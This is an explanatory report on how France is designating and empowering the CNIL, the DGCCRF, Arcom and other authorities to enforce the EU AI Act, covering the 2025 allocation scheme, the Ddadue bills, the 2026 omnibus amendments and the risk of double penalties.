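# Enforcing the EU AI Act in France: the DGCCRF, the CNIL and the other designated authorities

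## What the AI Act requires each member state to set up

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It leaves most supervision of AI systems to authorities that each member state must name. France published a plan in September 2025 to share that work among existing bodies, but by early December 2026 the French Parliament had not adopted the law that would put the plan into force.

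The AI Act is an EU regulation and applies directly, so companies and public bodies in France have had to obey its bans since February 2025 with no French statute repeating them. France still needs a law to enforce them. An authority must be responsible for investigating breaches, with the legal power to demand documents or enter premises, and any fine it imposes needs a legal basis that will hold up in court. Article 70 obliges member states to name the authorities, and Article 99(1), as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reworded it, obliges them to lay down the rules on penalties. Most of the investigative powers come from an older EU law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which requires states to confer them on their authorities.

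A Senate report on the first of two bills that cover the AI Act describes the bill's digital part as mainly an exercise in naming authorities for new European regulations (Duplomb, Gremillet and Housseau, 2026, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*).

### Which rules fall to national authorities

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Companies that sell or use high-risk systems must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside certification under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control.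 Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties, which require providers to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine and to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text. Other systems, such as spam filters and most office software, carry minimal risk and have hardly any specific duties attached.

National authorities supervise compliance with most of the AI Act. The main exception is general-purpose AI models, the large models that can serve many different tasks and on which companies build chatbots and other products. Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models themselves.

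It is harder to tell which authority supervises systems built on those models, and the rule changed in July 2026. The amending regulation, usually called the digital omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same corporate group. (The older text covered only systems whose maker had also developed the model.) The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online intermediaries.

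The first group has exceptions, and national authorities keep these:

- AI in products under the Annex I laws
- AI in critical infrastructure
- systems that police forces or border authorities provide, and those that financial institutions provide for their financial services
- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office's exclusive competence is also limited, in most cases, to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It covers a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a laboratory trains a model and sells its own chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises the laboratory. A French start-up that rents the same model to build a CV-sorting tool would answer to a French authority, and so would a French employer that uses either product. French authorities therefore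 do not supervise the makers of the best-known chatbots, but they do supervise nearly all deployers and every company that builds on somebody else's model.

The AI Office and the national authorities also depend on each other. The AI Office can inspect business premises, and national authorities must assist it. It can also ask them to investigate on its behalf, and it must notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send it a reasoned request, and the AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. Under Article 75(2a), the request goes through the country's single point of contact, so a state that has not named one cannot use the procedure as written. Individuals can still complain to the AI Office directly.

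### The authorities under Article 70

Article 70(1) requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority (activeMind.legal, *Article 70*). Together, these are the state's "national competent authorities".

The market surveillance authority enforces the Act. It takes complaints from anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties.

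The notifying authority assesses, approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems before sale. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how states apply the Act, this outside certification applies only to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already needed it. To reduce duplicate paperwork, the 2026 amendments let certifiers make one application for approval under both product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for it. Certifiers already approved under product law have until 28 January 2028 to apply under the Act.

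If a state names several market surveillance authorities, one of them must serve as the single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes Germany's as the only channel for the Commission and the contact points of other states. The public is supposed to use it too, which matters in a country with many authorities because someone harmed by an AI system can hardly be expected to know which regulator covers that system.

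Both kinds of authority must act independently, impartially and without bias. This rule governs their conduct and does not require them to be institutionally independent of government. The Act's preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lets states appoint "any kind of public entity", so a department of a ministry can qualify. Article 70(3) also requires authorities to have adequate resources, including enough permanent staff who understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. States must report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' funding and staffing. The Act does not specify how many inspectors would be enough.

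Member states have used their freedom to choose authorities in very different ways. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named fifteen existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. France's plan is closer to Ireland's, with the work divided among many authorities.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, notify the Commission of them and publish their contact details. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted only nine of the twenty-seven that had designated both kinds of authority. It placed France among twelve with "partial clarity", based on a legislative proposal. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a late state. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records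 that, during the negotiations on the omnibus, Germany suggested a later deadline or a pause before such proceedings, and Ireland asked the other states to consider the idea. The final text did not change the deadline.

Each state's authorities must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test AI systems before putting them on the market. States may share a sandbox, and the deadline under the omnibus is 2 August 2027.

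### Where Article 74 narrows the choice

A state is less free than Article 70 alone suggests, because Article 74 settles part of the allocation in advance.

For AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the default authority is the one that already regulates the product. A state may choose another relevant authority in appropriate circumstances, provided it ensures coordination. Where the sector's own procedures for dealing with dangerous products offer equivalent protection, they apply instead of the AI Act's. This means a manufacturer doesn't face two regulators over one device, but medical device inspectors must learn to assess machine-learning systems. The omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August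 2028.

For banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms, the financial supervisor is the default authority. The rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 74.6*, covers only high-risk AI in "direct connection" with financial services. A bank's credit-scoring model would therefore fall to the financial supervisor, but its software for sorting job applicants probably would not. Here too, a state may choose another authority.

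The Act limits a state's choice of authority most tightly for AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections. Article 74(8), which the legal commentary *Article 74* (2024) sets out in full, covers biometric systems used for those purposes and the other high-risk uses that Annex III lists under law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For these, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on police data. Those conditions include complete independence, so an ordinary ministry department would not qualify. Supervision must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

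Outside these areas, member states can choose which authority is responsible. Article 74 does not specify who should supervise AI in ordinary hiring or education, or who should enforce most of the bans and the transparency duties.

Splitting the work this way creates a risk that two authorities will interpret the same rule differently. Article 74(10) (European Commission, *Article 74*) requires member states to facilitate coordination between the AI Act authorities and the bodies that supervise related EU law, but it does not prescribe how.

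### Access to documents for rights bodies under Article 77

Article 77 covers a third kind of body, which is not one of the "competent authorities". These are public bodies that already enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as an equality body that handles discrimination complaints. The Act helps them obtain evidence but gives them no power to impose fines under its own rules. A body looking into whether a recruitment tool disadvantages women can ask for the technical documentation that the provider had to write, if it needs the documentation to fulfil its mandate. If the documentation is not enough to settle the matter, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

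The 2026 amendments changed how rights bodies get access to documents. Under the original text, a rights body could request the documents itself and had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now sends the request to that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The amended paragraph is also no longer restricted to the high-risk uses in Annex III. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

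This probably helps a small equality body that would struggle to get files from a foreign company, but the body then depends on another authority being in place. Member states had to list their rights bodies by 2 November 2024, well before the deadline for the other authorities, and all twenty-seven have now done so. France has three bodies on the Commission's list, but the authorities that should receive their requests still have no basis in French law.

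### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament voted for the omnibus on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, days before the high-risk duties would have started to apply. Its preamble lists delays in setting up national authorities and in producing technical standards among the reasons for postponing those duties. Delays in member states such as France therefore helped give companies everywhere more time to comply.

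| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans; duties on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities, general-purpose models and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties and market surveillance |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of synthetic content by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 |
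| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |

High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start to apply to their category are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

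The new bans cover AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not consented (the output of so-called nudification apps). A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban by marketing a system without reasonable safeguards if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. A user breaks it only by using the system to make such material. A national authority would normally handle a case about a nudification app built on another company's model, while the AI Office would handle one about an image generator inside a very large social network.

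The French gap already matters for the bans and the transparency duties. Parliament has about another year before the first duties for high-risk systems apply, though authorities would need part of that time to hire and train people.

Four bodies have leading roles in the French plan:

- The DGCCRF is the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control.
- The CNIL is France's independent data protection authority.
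- Arcom is the independent regulator of broadcasting and online communication.
- The DGE is the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, which promotes business and industry.

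## Choosing the authorities and dividing the work

The French government chose to share the work among existing regulators rather than create a new AI regulator or make an existing body such as the CNIL the lead. On 9 September 2025 the DGE published a scheme, still only a plan, that would make seventeen existing bodies market surveillance authorities.

### The three options

De Mercey and Ravier (2023) considered who should lead enforcement of the AI Act in France while the Act was still a draft. Their report to the economy minister, *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, found no natural candidate. Whoever enforced the Act would need to understand the ethics, law and economics of AI as well as technical fields such as data processing, robustness and security, and no French body covered them all.

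De Mercey and Ravier thought this might lead the government to consider a new authority, although their terms of reference did not let them propose one. A single regulator could bring scarce specialists together and interpret the rules consistently, but it could not have replaced the existing regulators. Drawing on the example of cybersecurity, de Mercey and Ravier argued that AI regulation would not work unless sector regulators took it up themselves. Article 74 likewise assigns products and finance to sector regulators by default. They also suggested a forum where the existing regulators could coordinate their work.

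The CNIL was the obvious candidate for lead regulator because AI systems that assess people nearly always process personal data, and the CNIL already polices the use of such data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, on which the CNIL sits, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for data protection authorities to become the national AI supervisors. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, recommended making the CNIL the national AI regulator.

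By July 2024 the Board was asking for somewhat less. It wanted data protection authorities to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, and to serve as the single point of contact. It also asked states to consider them for the other sensitive uses in Annex III. France's scheme largely follows the Board on high-risk uses but makes the DGCCRF the single point of contact.

The GDPR is a precedent for relying on one kind of authority. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, describes a "golden age" of digital regulation in which the GDPR was applied very coherently, partly because of the network of national data protection authorities. But the AI Act is also a product safety law, and the CNIL has no background in certifying lifts or medical devices.

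Some businesses may also have worried that the CNIL, as lead authority, would do too little to encourage innovation and competition. In 2023, in a case that didn't concern AI, the CNIL and Arcep, the telecoms and postal regulator, both wanted to supervise data intermediaries, companies that help others share data. After interviews, particularly with business representatives, de Mercey and Ravier judged Arcep better placed to encourage innovation and competition, and Arcep was given the role in 2024.

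Duplomb and colleagues report that the DGE told the Senate it had chosen authorities for their existing powers and sector expertise, so a company that already has a regulator should keep it for AI. A medical device manufacturer would deal with inspectors who know its products, and the state would not have to build a new institution. But De Mercey and Ravier had already warned that giving each new EU task to the nearest existing body, or to whichever had the most weight in government, was reaching its limits.

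### Bans and transparency duties

Only the CNIL, the DGCCRF and Arcom would enforce the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50.

| Rule | Planned authority |
|---|---|
| **Bans** | |
| Harmful manipulation or deception | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | CNIL |
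| Untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases | CNIL |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | CNIL |
| Biometric categorisation to infer race, political opinions and similar traits | CNIL |
| Real-time remote biometric identification for policing | CNIL |
| **Transparency duties** | |
| Making clear that a person is dealing with AI | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Marking synthetic images, sound, video and text | DGCCRF and Arcom |
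| Disclosing emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | CNIL |
| Disclosing deepfakes | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Disclosing AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Arcom |

Duplomb and colleagues explain that the work is divided so that practices that depend on personal data go to the CNIL, exploitation and manipulation to Arcom, and harm to consumers to the DGCCRF. This works well for facial recognition, where the CNIL would act alone, but less well for a shopping assistant that manipulates customers into buying things, because that is both manipulation and consumer harm. The published scheme lists both Arcom and the DGCCRF for such a case without specifying which should take it.

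### High-risk uses and products

The CNIL would supervise most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, though it would share several of these areas.

| Sensitive use | Planned authority |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | CNIL |
| Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials of the economy and ecology ministries |
| Education | CNIL |
| Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Hiring and managing workers | CNIL |
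| Credit, insurance and other financial services from financial institutions | ACPR, the supervisor of banks and insurers |
| Other essential services, such as public benefits | CNIL |
| Policing | CNIL |
| Border control | CNIL |
| Systems that judicial authorities put into service or use | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes |
| Other systems for the administration of justice | CNIL |
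| Elections and other democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |

The independence that Article 74 requires rules out the DGCCRF for policing, borders, justice and elections. The scheme assigns oversight of systems used by the courts to the judiciary itself. The Cour de cassation is the highest court for civil and criminal cases, and the Cour des comptes audits public money and heads the financial courts. Presumably each of the three institutions would oversee its own branch, so that no outside regulator interferes with judges.

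For AI in regulated products, the scheme mostly follows the existing division of product inspections.

| Product | Planned authority |
|---|---|
| Machinery | Labour directorate, agriculture ministry and DGCCRF |
| Protective equipment | Labour directorate, agriculture ministry and DGCCRF |
| Toys | DGCCRF |
| Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics | ANSM, the medicines agency, and DGCCRF |
| Radio equipment | ANFR, the radio frequency agency, and DGCCRF |
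| Pressure equipment | Risk prevention directorate and DGCCRF |
| Gas appliances; equipment for explosive atmospheres | Risk prevention directorate |
| Lifts | Housing and planning directorate |
| Cableways | Transport directorate |
| Recreational boats | Maritime affairs directorate |

*EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on AI-Regulation.com, counts fifteen of the scheme's use cases for the CNIL, fourteen for the DGCCRF and seven for Arcom. Most of the other authorities have between one and three. The totals overlap because two authorities are often listed for the same use case. The CNIL would handle ten of its fifteen alone. The DGCCRF would act alone only on toys and vocational training, and Arcom only on text about matters of public interest.

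### Changes since September 2025

The digital omnibus of July 2026 made parts of the scheme out of date. The scheme lists only the original eight bans, so it names no authority to enforce the two new ones, on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Arcom could plausibly take them on because it regulates online communication, and so could the CNIL, because an image of a recognisable person is personal data.

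Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery, so the three bodies in that row have much less to do under the Act. Because the AI Office has taken over supervision of many chatbots and image generators, the DGCCRF and Arcom would share fewer cases than the 2025 table indicates.

The final allocation depends on Parliament. The Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026) records that the economy minister presented a new bill to adapt French law to EU law. The bill has 52 articles and covers the AI Act, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (3 December 2026). Any law that Parliament adopts will prevail over the 2025 scheme where the two differ.

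### Four cases

If a French start-up sold a CV-sorting tool built on another company's model, the CNIL would supervise both the start-up and the employers using the tool, because it is responsible for AI used in hiring. The CNIL already checks how they handle applicants' personal data, so in this case the government keeps its promise of a familiar regulator. If the start-up added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would also have to make clear to them that they are talking to a machine. The DGCCRF and Arcom would enforce that duty.

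A bank that develops a credit score for its own lending would answer to the ACPR. If it also used AI to sort job applications, it would answer to the CNIL for that. The scheme makes the ACPR responsible for financial services "by financial institutions", so a data company that calculates credit scores but is not a financial institution would probably fall to the CNIL. If a bank bought those scores, the ACPR could examine how the bank uses them while the CNIL examines the supplier. In all these cases, the CNIL keeps its separate powers over personal data.

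The DGCCRF would supervise exam-grading software used in vocational training, while the CNIL would supervise the same software in a secondary school or university. A company selling to both markets would therefore have two supervisors for one product. The reason for the split may be that the DGCCRF already deals with training companies as businesses selling to consumers. It is less clear which authority would be responsible for software used in a vocational secondary school, since it is both a school and a place of vocational training.

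A connected radio device is high-risk only if it needs outside certification and its AI either has a safety role or is itself the regulated product. An ordinary smart speaker may therefore be subject only to transparency duties. For high-risk devices, the scheme lists the ANFR and the DGCCRF. Duplomb and colleagues use radio equipment as an example of an existing regulator taking on AI in the products it already oversees, but they mention only the ANFR. A connected toy would involve the same two bodies, because the DGCCRF also supervises toy safety.

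### The two coordinators and the technical pool

The scheme divides coordination between two departments of the economy ministry. The DGCCRF would handle operational coordination and serve as single point of contact. It would also represent the French authorities in the AI Board subgroup where national market surveillance authorities exchange information. The Board is a committee of member states that helps coordinate how they apply the Act. According to Duplomb and colleagues, the DGCCRF would also share its market surveillance experience and procedures with the other authorities. This could help the CNIL and Arcom, whose main work is not product inspection.

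The DGE would handle strategy. It would represent France on the AI Board, deal with the wider AI industry and keep enforcement in line with the government's other AI policies. It is not one of the seventeen and would not supervise companies under the scheme, but it houses the "single liaison office" required by the EU's 2019 law on product checks. France would therefore have a single liaison office in one department and a single point of contact in another, and outsiders may well confuse the two.

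ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would help the authorities check whether AI systems comply, as would PEReN, a government centre that provides data and software expertise to digital regulators. A directorate that inspects cableways may rarely see an AI system and could hardly justify its own team of machine-learning engineers. *EU AI Act Implementation* presents sharing ANSSI's and PEReN's experts among all the authorities as an answer to small budgets and a shortage of recruits.

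### Complexity, capacity and independence

Duplomb and colleagues call the scheme complex for the administration but, in principle, simple for companies. That is fair for a company with one kind of product, but a bank that builds its own customer chatbot, lending model and recruitment tool could have to deal with the ACPR, the CNIL, the DGCCRF and Arcom. *EU AI Act Implementation* warns that sharing enforcement this widely requires a clear division of responsibilities to avoid duplicated work.

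The authorities have some practice in working together. The CNIL and the DGCCRF renewed a cooperation agreement in January 2019 that provides for joint inspections and shared expertise, including on investigation tools. This should help with social scoring, the one ban they would share. Arcom and the DGCCRF would share five rules, yet de Mercey and Ravier's 2023 table of the main links between regulators shows no link between them. The Digital Services Act has since given all three authorities a role in its enforcement, with Arcom as coordinator. Still, the published scheme does not say that the DGCCRF can settle disagreements about who takes a case, so the authorities would probably have to cover this in agreements between themselves.

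Expertise is a more serious problem. Duplomb and colleagues note that many of the authorities will have to work hard to build solid AI expertise quickly. The postponed deadlines help the product inspectors most. They help the CNIL much less, because it would enforce most of the bans, which already apply, and oversee most of the sensitive uses, where the duties start eight months earlier than for products.

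The shared pool relieves some of this pressure, but it has other work. In 2023 de Mercey and Ravier already recommended more resources for PEReN because of the demands of regulating large platforms. They also wanted it to give priority to certain requests from regulators, notably those about the Digital Services Act and the EU's Data Act. AI Act cases would add to these requests. An outside engineer can test a model, but the authority must still know what to ask for and decide whether the result breaks the law.

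The criticism about independence concerns the DGCCRF and the DGE, which both answer to a minister and would coordinate the CNIL, Arcom and the highest courts. The DGE is also responsible for promoting French industry. However, the AI Act allows ministry departments to serve as authorities, and coordinating the CNIL does not mean giving it orders. There is also a democratic argument for involving ministers. De Mercey and Ravier accept that effective regulation may need to be independent, but hold that elected politicians should still set its main objectives.

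De Mercey and Ravier proposed a different arrangement for the Digital Services Act. A special panel inside Arcom would act as coordinator, with the other authorities present and the state's representative only an observer. They also reported that independent authorities welcomed the idea of a network of digital regulators, provided it did not threaten their independence.

This could matter in practice because of the DGCCRF's role as contact point. If the CNIL suspected an AI laboratory's own product of illegally inferring workers' emotions, it would need the AI Office to act, and its formal request would have to go through the DGCCRF. There is little danger if the DGCCRF simply forwards the file, but if it could delay the file or ask for changes, the economy ministry would have influence over an independent authority's case. The French law should therefore make clear that the DGCCRF must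 pass such requests on.

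## Passing the law that gives the authorities their powers

The government cannot put its September 2025 scheme into force by decree. Sébastien Martin, the minister who defended the AI provisions in the Senate, told senators that Parliament must decide by law which authority or department checks which uses of AI. The government put these provisions in a much larger bill, of a type known as a Ddadue. By early December 2026 it had tabled a second such bill, and Parliament had still not adopted the first.

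### What a Ddadue bill is

Ddadue stands for *diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, or "various provisions adapting to European Union law". A Ddadue bill gathers the changes that recent EU laws require in French law, however unrelated they are. Duplomb and colleagues count five such bills in five years. The November 2025 bill had 70 articles and dealt with 75 EU texts, according to Serge Papin, the minister who presented it. Its many subjects included electricity contracts, packaging waste, airport noise maps, fishing and sailors' paid leave.

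Parliament could hardly find time for a separate bill on every EU regulation, and the AI provisions probably looked suitable for a Ddadue because they mostly name authorities. The government also used the accelerated procedure, under which each house normally reads a bill once before a joint committee seeks a compromise.

The disadvantage is that the AI provisions can move only as fast as the rest of the bill. Article 33, for example, would let police take fingerprints and photographs to consult EU databases during identity checks. Socialist and Communist senators tried to delete it, and the Socialists argued that it violated constitutional principles. Shipowners worried about another article, which backdated sailors' leave rights to 2009. Either dispute could prolong debate on the bill.

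A dispute over one article can also lead to a referral to the Conseil constitutionnel, and the president cannot sign any part of the law until the Conseil has finished its review. The previous Ddadue went through this review. The Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025) cites a Conseil decision dated the day before the law.

### Withdrawn clauses and late amendments

The government first planned to set out the whole division of work in Article 24 of the bill, but the Conseil d'État objected when it reviewed the draft. The DGE told Duplomb and colleagues that the Conseil found the drafting unfinished and saw no mechanism to stop several authorities from punishing a company for the same act, in breach of the principle of *ne bis in idem*.

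The government withdrew the clauses and kept a much shorter Article 24, which stated that AI systems are subject to the AI Act and adopted the Act's definitions. The article changed almost nothing in law, since the AI Act already applies directly. But amendments in the French Parliament must have some connection with the bill, so keeping an article on AI meant the government could add the withdrawn clauses back later.

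On 4 February 2026 the Senate's economic affairs committee adopted the short article unchanged. The committee noted that France had missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 and asked the government to table the missing provisions in time for the full Senate's debate. Marie-Lise Housseau, the committee's rapporteur for the digital articles, later told the Senate that France could not implement the parts of the AI Act already in force because it had not designated the authorities.

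The Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026), the official summary of the debate on 17 February, records thirteen government amendments on the AI Act. Eleven gave individual authorities their roles, one dealt with cooperation between them, and one allowed the government to settle some remaining matters itself. The Senate adopted all thirteen. It voted on the whole bill the next day, as the Sénat's *Séance du mercredi 18 février 2026* (2026) shows.

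Several senators were unhappy with how the government had done this. Thomas Dossus, a Green, said the amendment on cooperation had arrived too late to analyse. Catherine Morin-Desailly, who sits on the CNIL, also regretted seeing it so late and asked what resources the authorities would receive. Vincent Louault compared the series of amendments without an impact study to an "uncontrolled skid". He voted for them anyway, but feared that senators would get the blame if an amendment contained a serious mistake.

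Louault had a point, because an amendment doesn't need the impact study and Conseil d'État opinion that a government bill does. The Conseil d'État had criticised the original clauses, and the government was able to put their replacements to a vote without consulting it again.

Martin replied that naming authorities is inevitably a heavy process for a state, and that budget debates had regrettably delayed the legislative calendar. These reasons may explain why the Senate debated a November bill only in February, but not why the government published its scheme five weeks after the EU deadline or why it then sent the Conseil d'État an unfinished draft.

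Morin-Desailly also asked twice whether the amendments took account of the digital omnibus, which the EU institutions were still negotiating. Martin said it was difficult to answer while the talks continued. The final omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dates from 8 July 2026, almost five months after the Senate's vote. Before adopting the Senate's clauses, Parliament would therefore have to check them against the regulation's new bans and changed rules on machinery.

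### What the Senate's text would do

The text that the Sénat adopted largely follows the 2025 scheme and settles some points the scheme left open. The Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes would each oversee high-risk AI in their own branch of the courts, through an independent supervisory body that French law already provides for. The DGE would also get a small enforcement role, with the power to investigate the organisations that certify AI in toys.

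If Parliament adopted this text, the government would still have to write the rules for regulatory sandboxes and for France's overseas territories, after consulting the CNIL and Arcom. It would have six months from the law's promulgation to do so. If it took the full six months, the law would have to be promulgated by 2 February 2027 for France to meet the EU's sandbox deadline that August.

The government had also wanted to set the powers of fundamental rights bodies in this way. Housseau objected that Parliament itself should define those powers. The Senate removed these powers from the authorisation, and Housseau told the government to propose them as amendments in the National Assembly.

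### One chatbot, two authorities

A companion chatbot for teenagers shows why the Conseil d'État was concerned about double punishment. Suppose a French company with worldwide turnover of €1 billion builds one on another company's model. When lonely users try to log off, the chatbot claims it will suffer without them. It discourages them from seeing friends and presses them to buy extra features. If this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause them significant harm, the company breaks the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age.

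The Senate's text lets the DGCCRF enforce that ban. Housseau told senators that Arcom would enforce it too. For a company of this size, the AI Act caps the fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which here is €70 million. If both authorities imposed the maximum, the company would pay €140 million for the same conduct.

The government addressed this with the amendment on cooperation, which became Article 55-2 in the Senate's text. It lets the authorities exchange files despite professional secrecy and the secrecy of criminal investigations. It also requires them to tell each other when they intend to start proceedings or impose a penalty under the AI Act. The DGCCRF and Arcom would therefore each have to warn the other before taking action against the chatbot company.

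This should prevent the two from duplicating a case by accident. But if both still want to proceed, Article 55-2 gives neither authority priority and does not require either to stop. The duty to warn also covers only penalties under the AI Act, although the same chatbot could lead to a DGCCRF fine under consumer law and a CNIL fine for misusing children's data.

EU case law suggests that two fines under the AI Act would be harder to defend than one under the AI Act and one under data protection law. In *bpost* (2022), the EU Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws with different aims. The rules must be clear, the authorities must coordinate, and the total penalty must be proportionate. In *Nordzucker*, decided the same day, it held that two competition authorities could not justify punishing the same facts under the same ban, because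 they would be pursuing the same aim. An AI Act fine combined with a data protection fine resembles *bpost*. If the DGCCRF and Arcom both fined the chatbot company under Article 5 of the AI Act, the case would look much more like *Nordzucker*.

An exchange of warnings therefore probably falls short of the guarantee that the Conseil d'État wanted. Parliament could strengthen it in several ways.

The law could name a lead authority for each shared rule, so that a second authority could not open its own case. For the ban on exploiting vulnerability, it might choose Arcom when the harm comes from the content and the DGCCRF when it comes from sales methods. That distinction would be hard to make for a chatbot that uses emotional pressure to sell things, and the company could challenge the authority's competence in court. Giving the case to whichever authority opens it first would be simpler, but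 that authority might not be the better qualified.

The Senate also adopted a change that Housseau, who presented it, said would leave the transparency duties to Arcom alone. But the final text still lets the DGCCRF enforce the duties to disclose chatbots, mark synthetic content and disclose deepfakes, so the two authorities would still share those three. The text does not let the DGCCRF enforce the duties to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest and to disclose emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, but neither did the 2025 scheme.

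Dossus proposed limiting the system to five authorities, each with its own field. He withdrew the proposal but warned that regulating AI sector by sector would soon reach its limits. His plan would have reduced the number of overlaps, but not removed the one between the DGCCRF and Arcom, because the DGCCRF would have kept consumer protection and Arcom content and platforms.

**Compulsory consultation.** One authority could decide the case after consulting the other, which would keep the expertise of both. But the authority consulted needs to see the file. Arcom, which the CNIL may consult under the government's plan, told Housseau that it could not give an informed opinion. The Senate therefore required the CNIL to hand over the necessary material, even where business secrecy or data protection would normally prevent this. Martin asked Housseau to withdraw the change because the amendment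 on cooperation already covered such exchanges and a special rule could be hard to interpret. Consultation would prevent a second fine only if the authority consulted also lost the right to bring its own case.

The law could cap the combined fines at the highest maximum that applies, which would be €70 million for the chatbot company. French constitutional case law already sets such a limit where two penalties can be combined. Article 99 of the AI Act also requires an authority to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement. But the company would still face two investigations and perhaps two contradictory decisions, and *ne bis in idem* protects people from a second prosecution as well as a second penalty.

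Giving one authority the lead, with a duty to consult the other, would best deal with the overlap between Arcom and the DGCCRF. A cap on total penalties is more useful where a company breaks the AI Act and another law at once, since EU law may then allow a penalty under each.

### The second bill and the election

After the Senate's vote, the bill was due to go next to the National Assembly, where Martin had promised more work on the exchange of information between the CNIL and Arcom. On 3 December 2026, more than nine months later, actuEL DJ reported that Parliament had still not adopted it. The budget debates that Martin blamed in February for the earlier delay cannot explain this one.

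The second Ddadue bill, which the government presented on 25 November 2026, is shorter but still covers many unrelated subjects. According to actuEL DJ, its 52 articles deal with the screening of foreign investments, environmental criminal law and new compliance rules, as well as the AI Act. The bill therefore carries the same risk that an unrelated dispute will hold up the AI provisions.

Vie publique, the government's public information site, lists an impact study among the bill's documents. The government also decided to publish the Conseil d'État's opinion on the bill, *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation*. The two documents give Parliament a better starting point than it had in February, provided that the AI clauses are already complete, but they will be of little help if the government again relies on late amendments.

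To resolve the earlier objections, the new bill must do more than repeat the Senate's text. It needs to name an authority for the two bans the omnibus created and settle which authority acts when two have jurisdiction. It also has to fit with the first bill, which contains its own AI clauses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | France misses the EU deadline for naming its authorities |
| 9 September 2025 | The DGE publishes the scheme |
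| November 2025 | The government tables the first Ddadue bill without the designation clauses |
| 4 February 2026 | The Senate committee adopts Article 24 unchanged and asks for the missing clauses |
| 17 February 2026 | The Senate adopts thirteen government amendments on the AI Act |
| 18 February 2026 | The Senate votes on the whole bill |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act |
| 25 November 2026 | The government presents the second Ddadue bill |
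| 3 December 2026 | The first bill is still not law |
| April 2027 | First round of the presidential election |

Parliament has little time to pass the bill before the election. It usually spends the autumn on the budget, and in 2017 and 2022 it stopped sitting around the end of February so that members could campaign. If it does so again, the government will have roughly January and February to get the bill through both houses.

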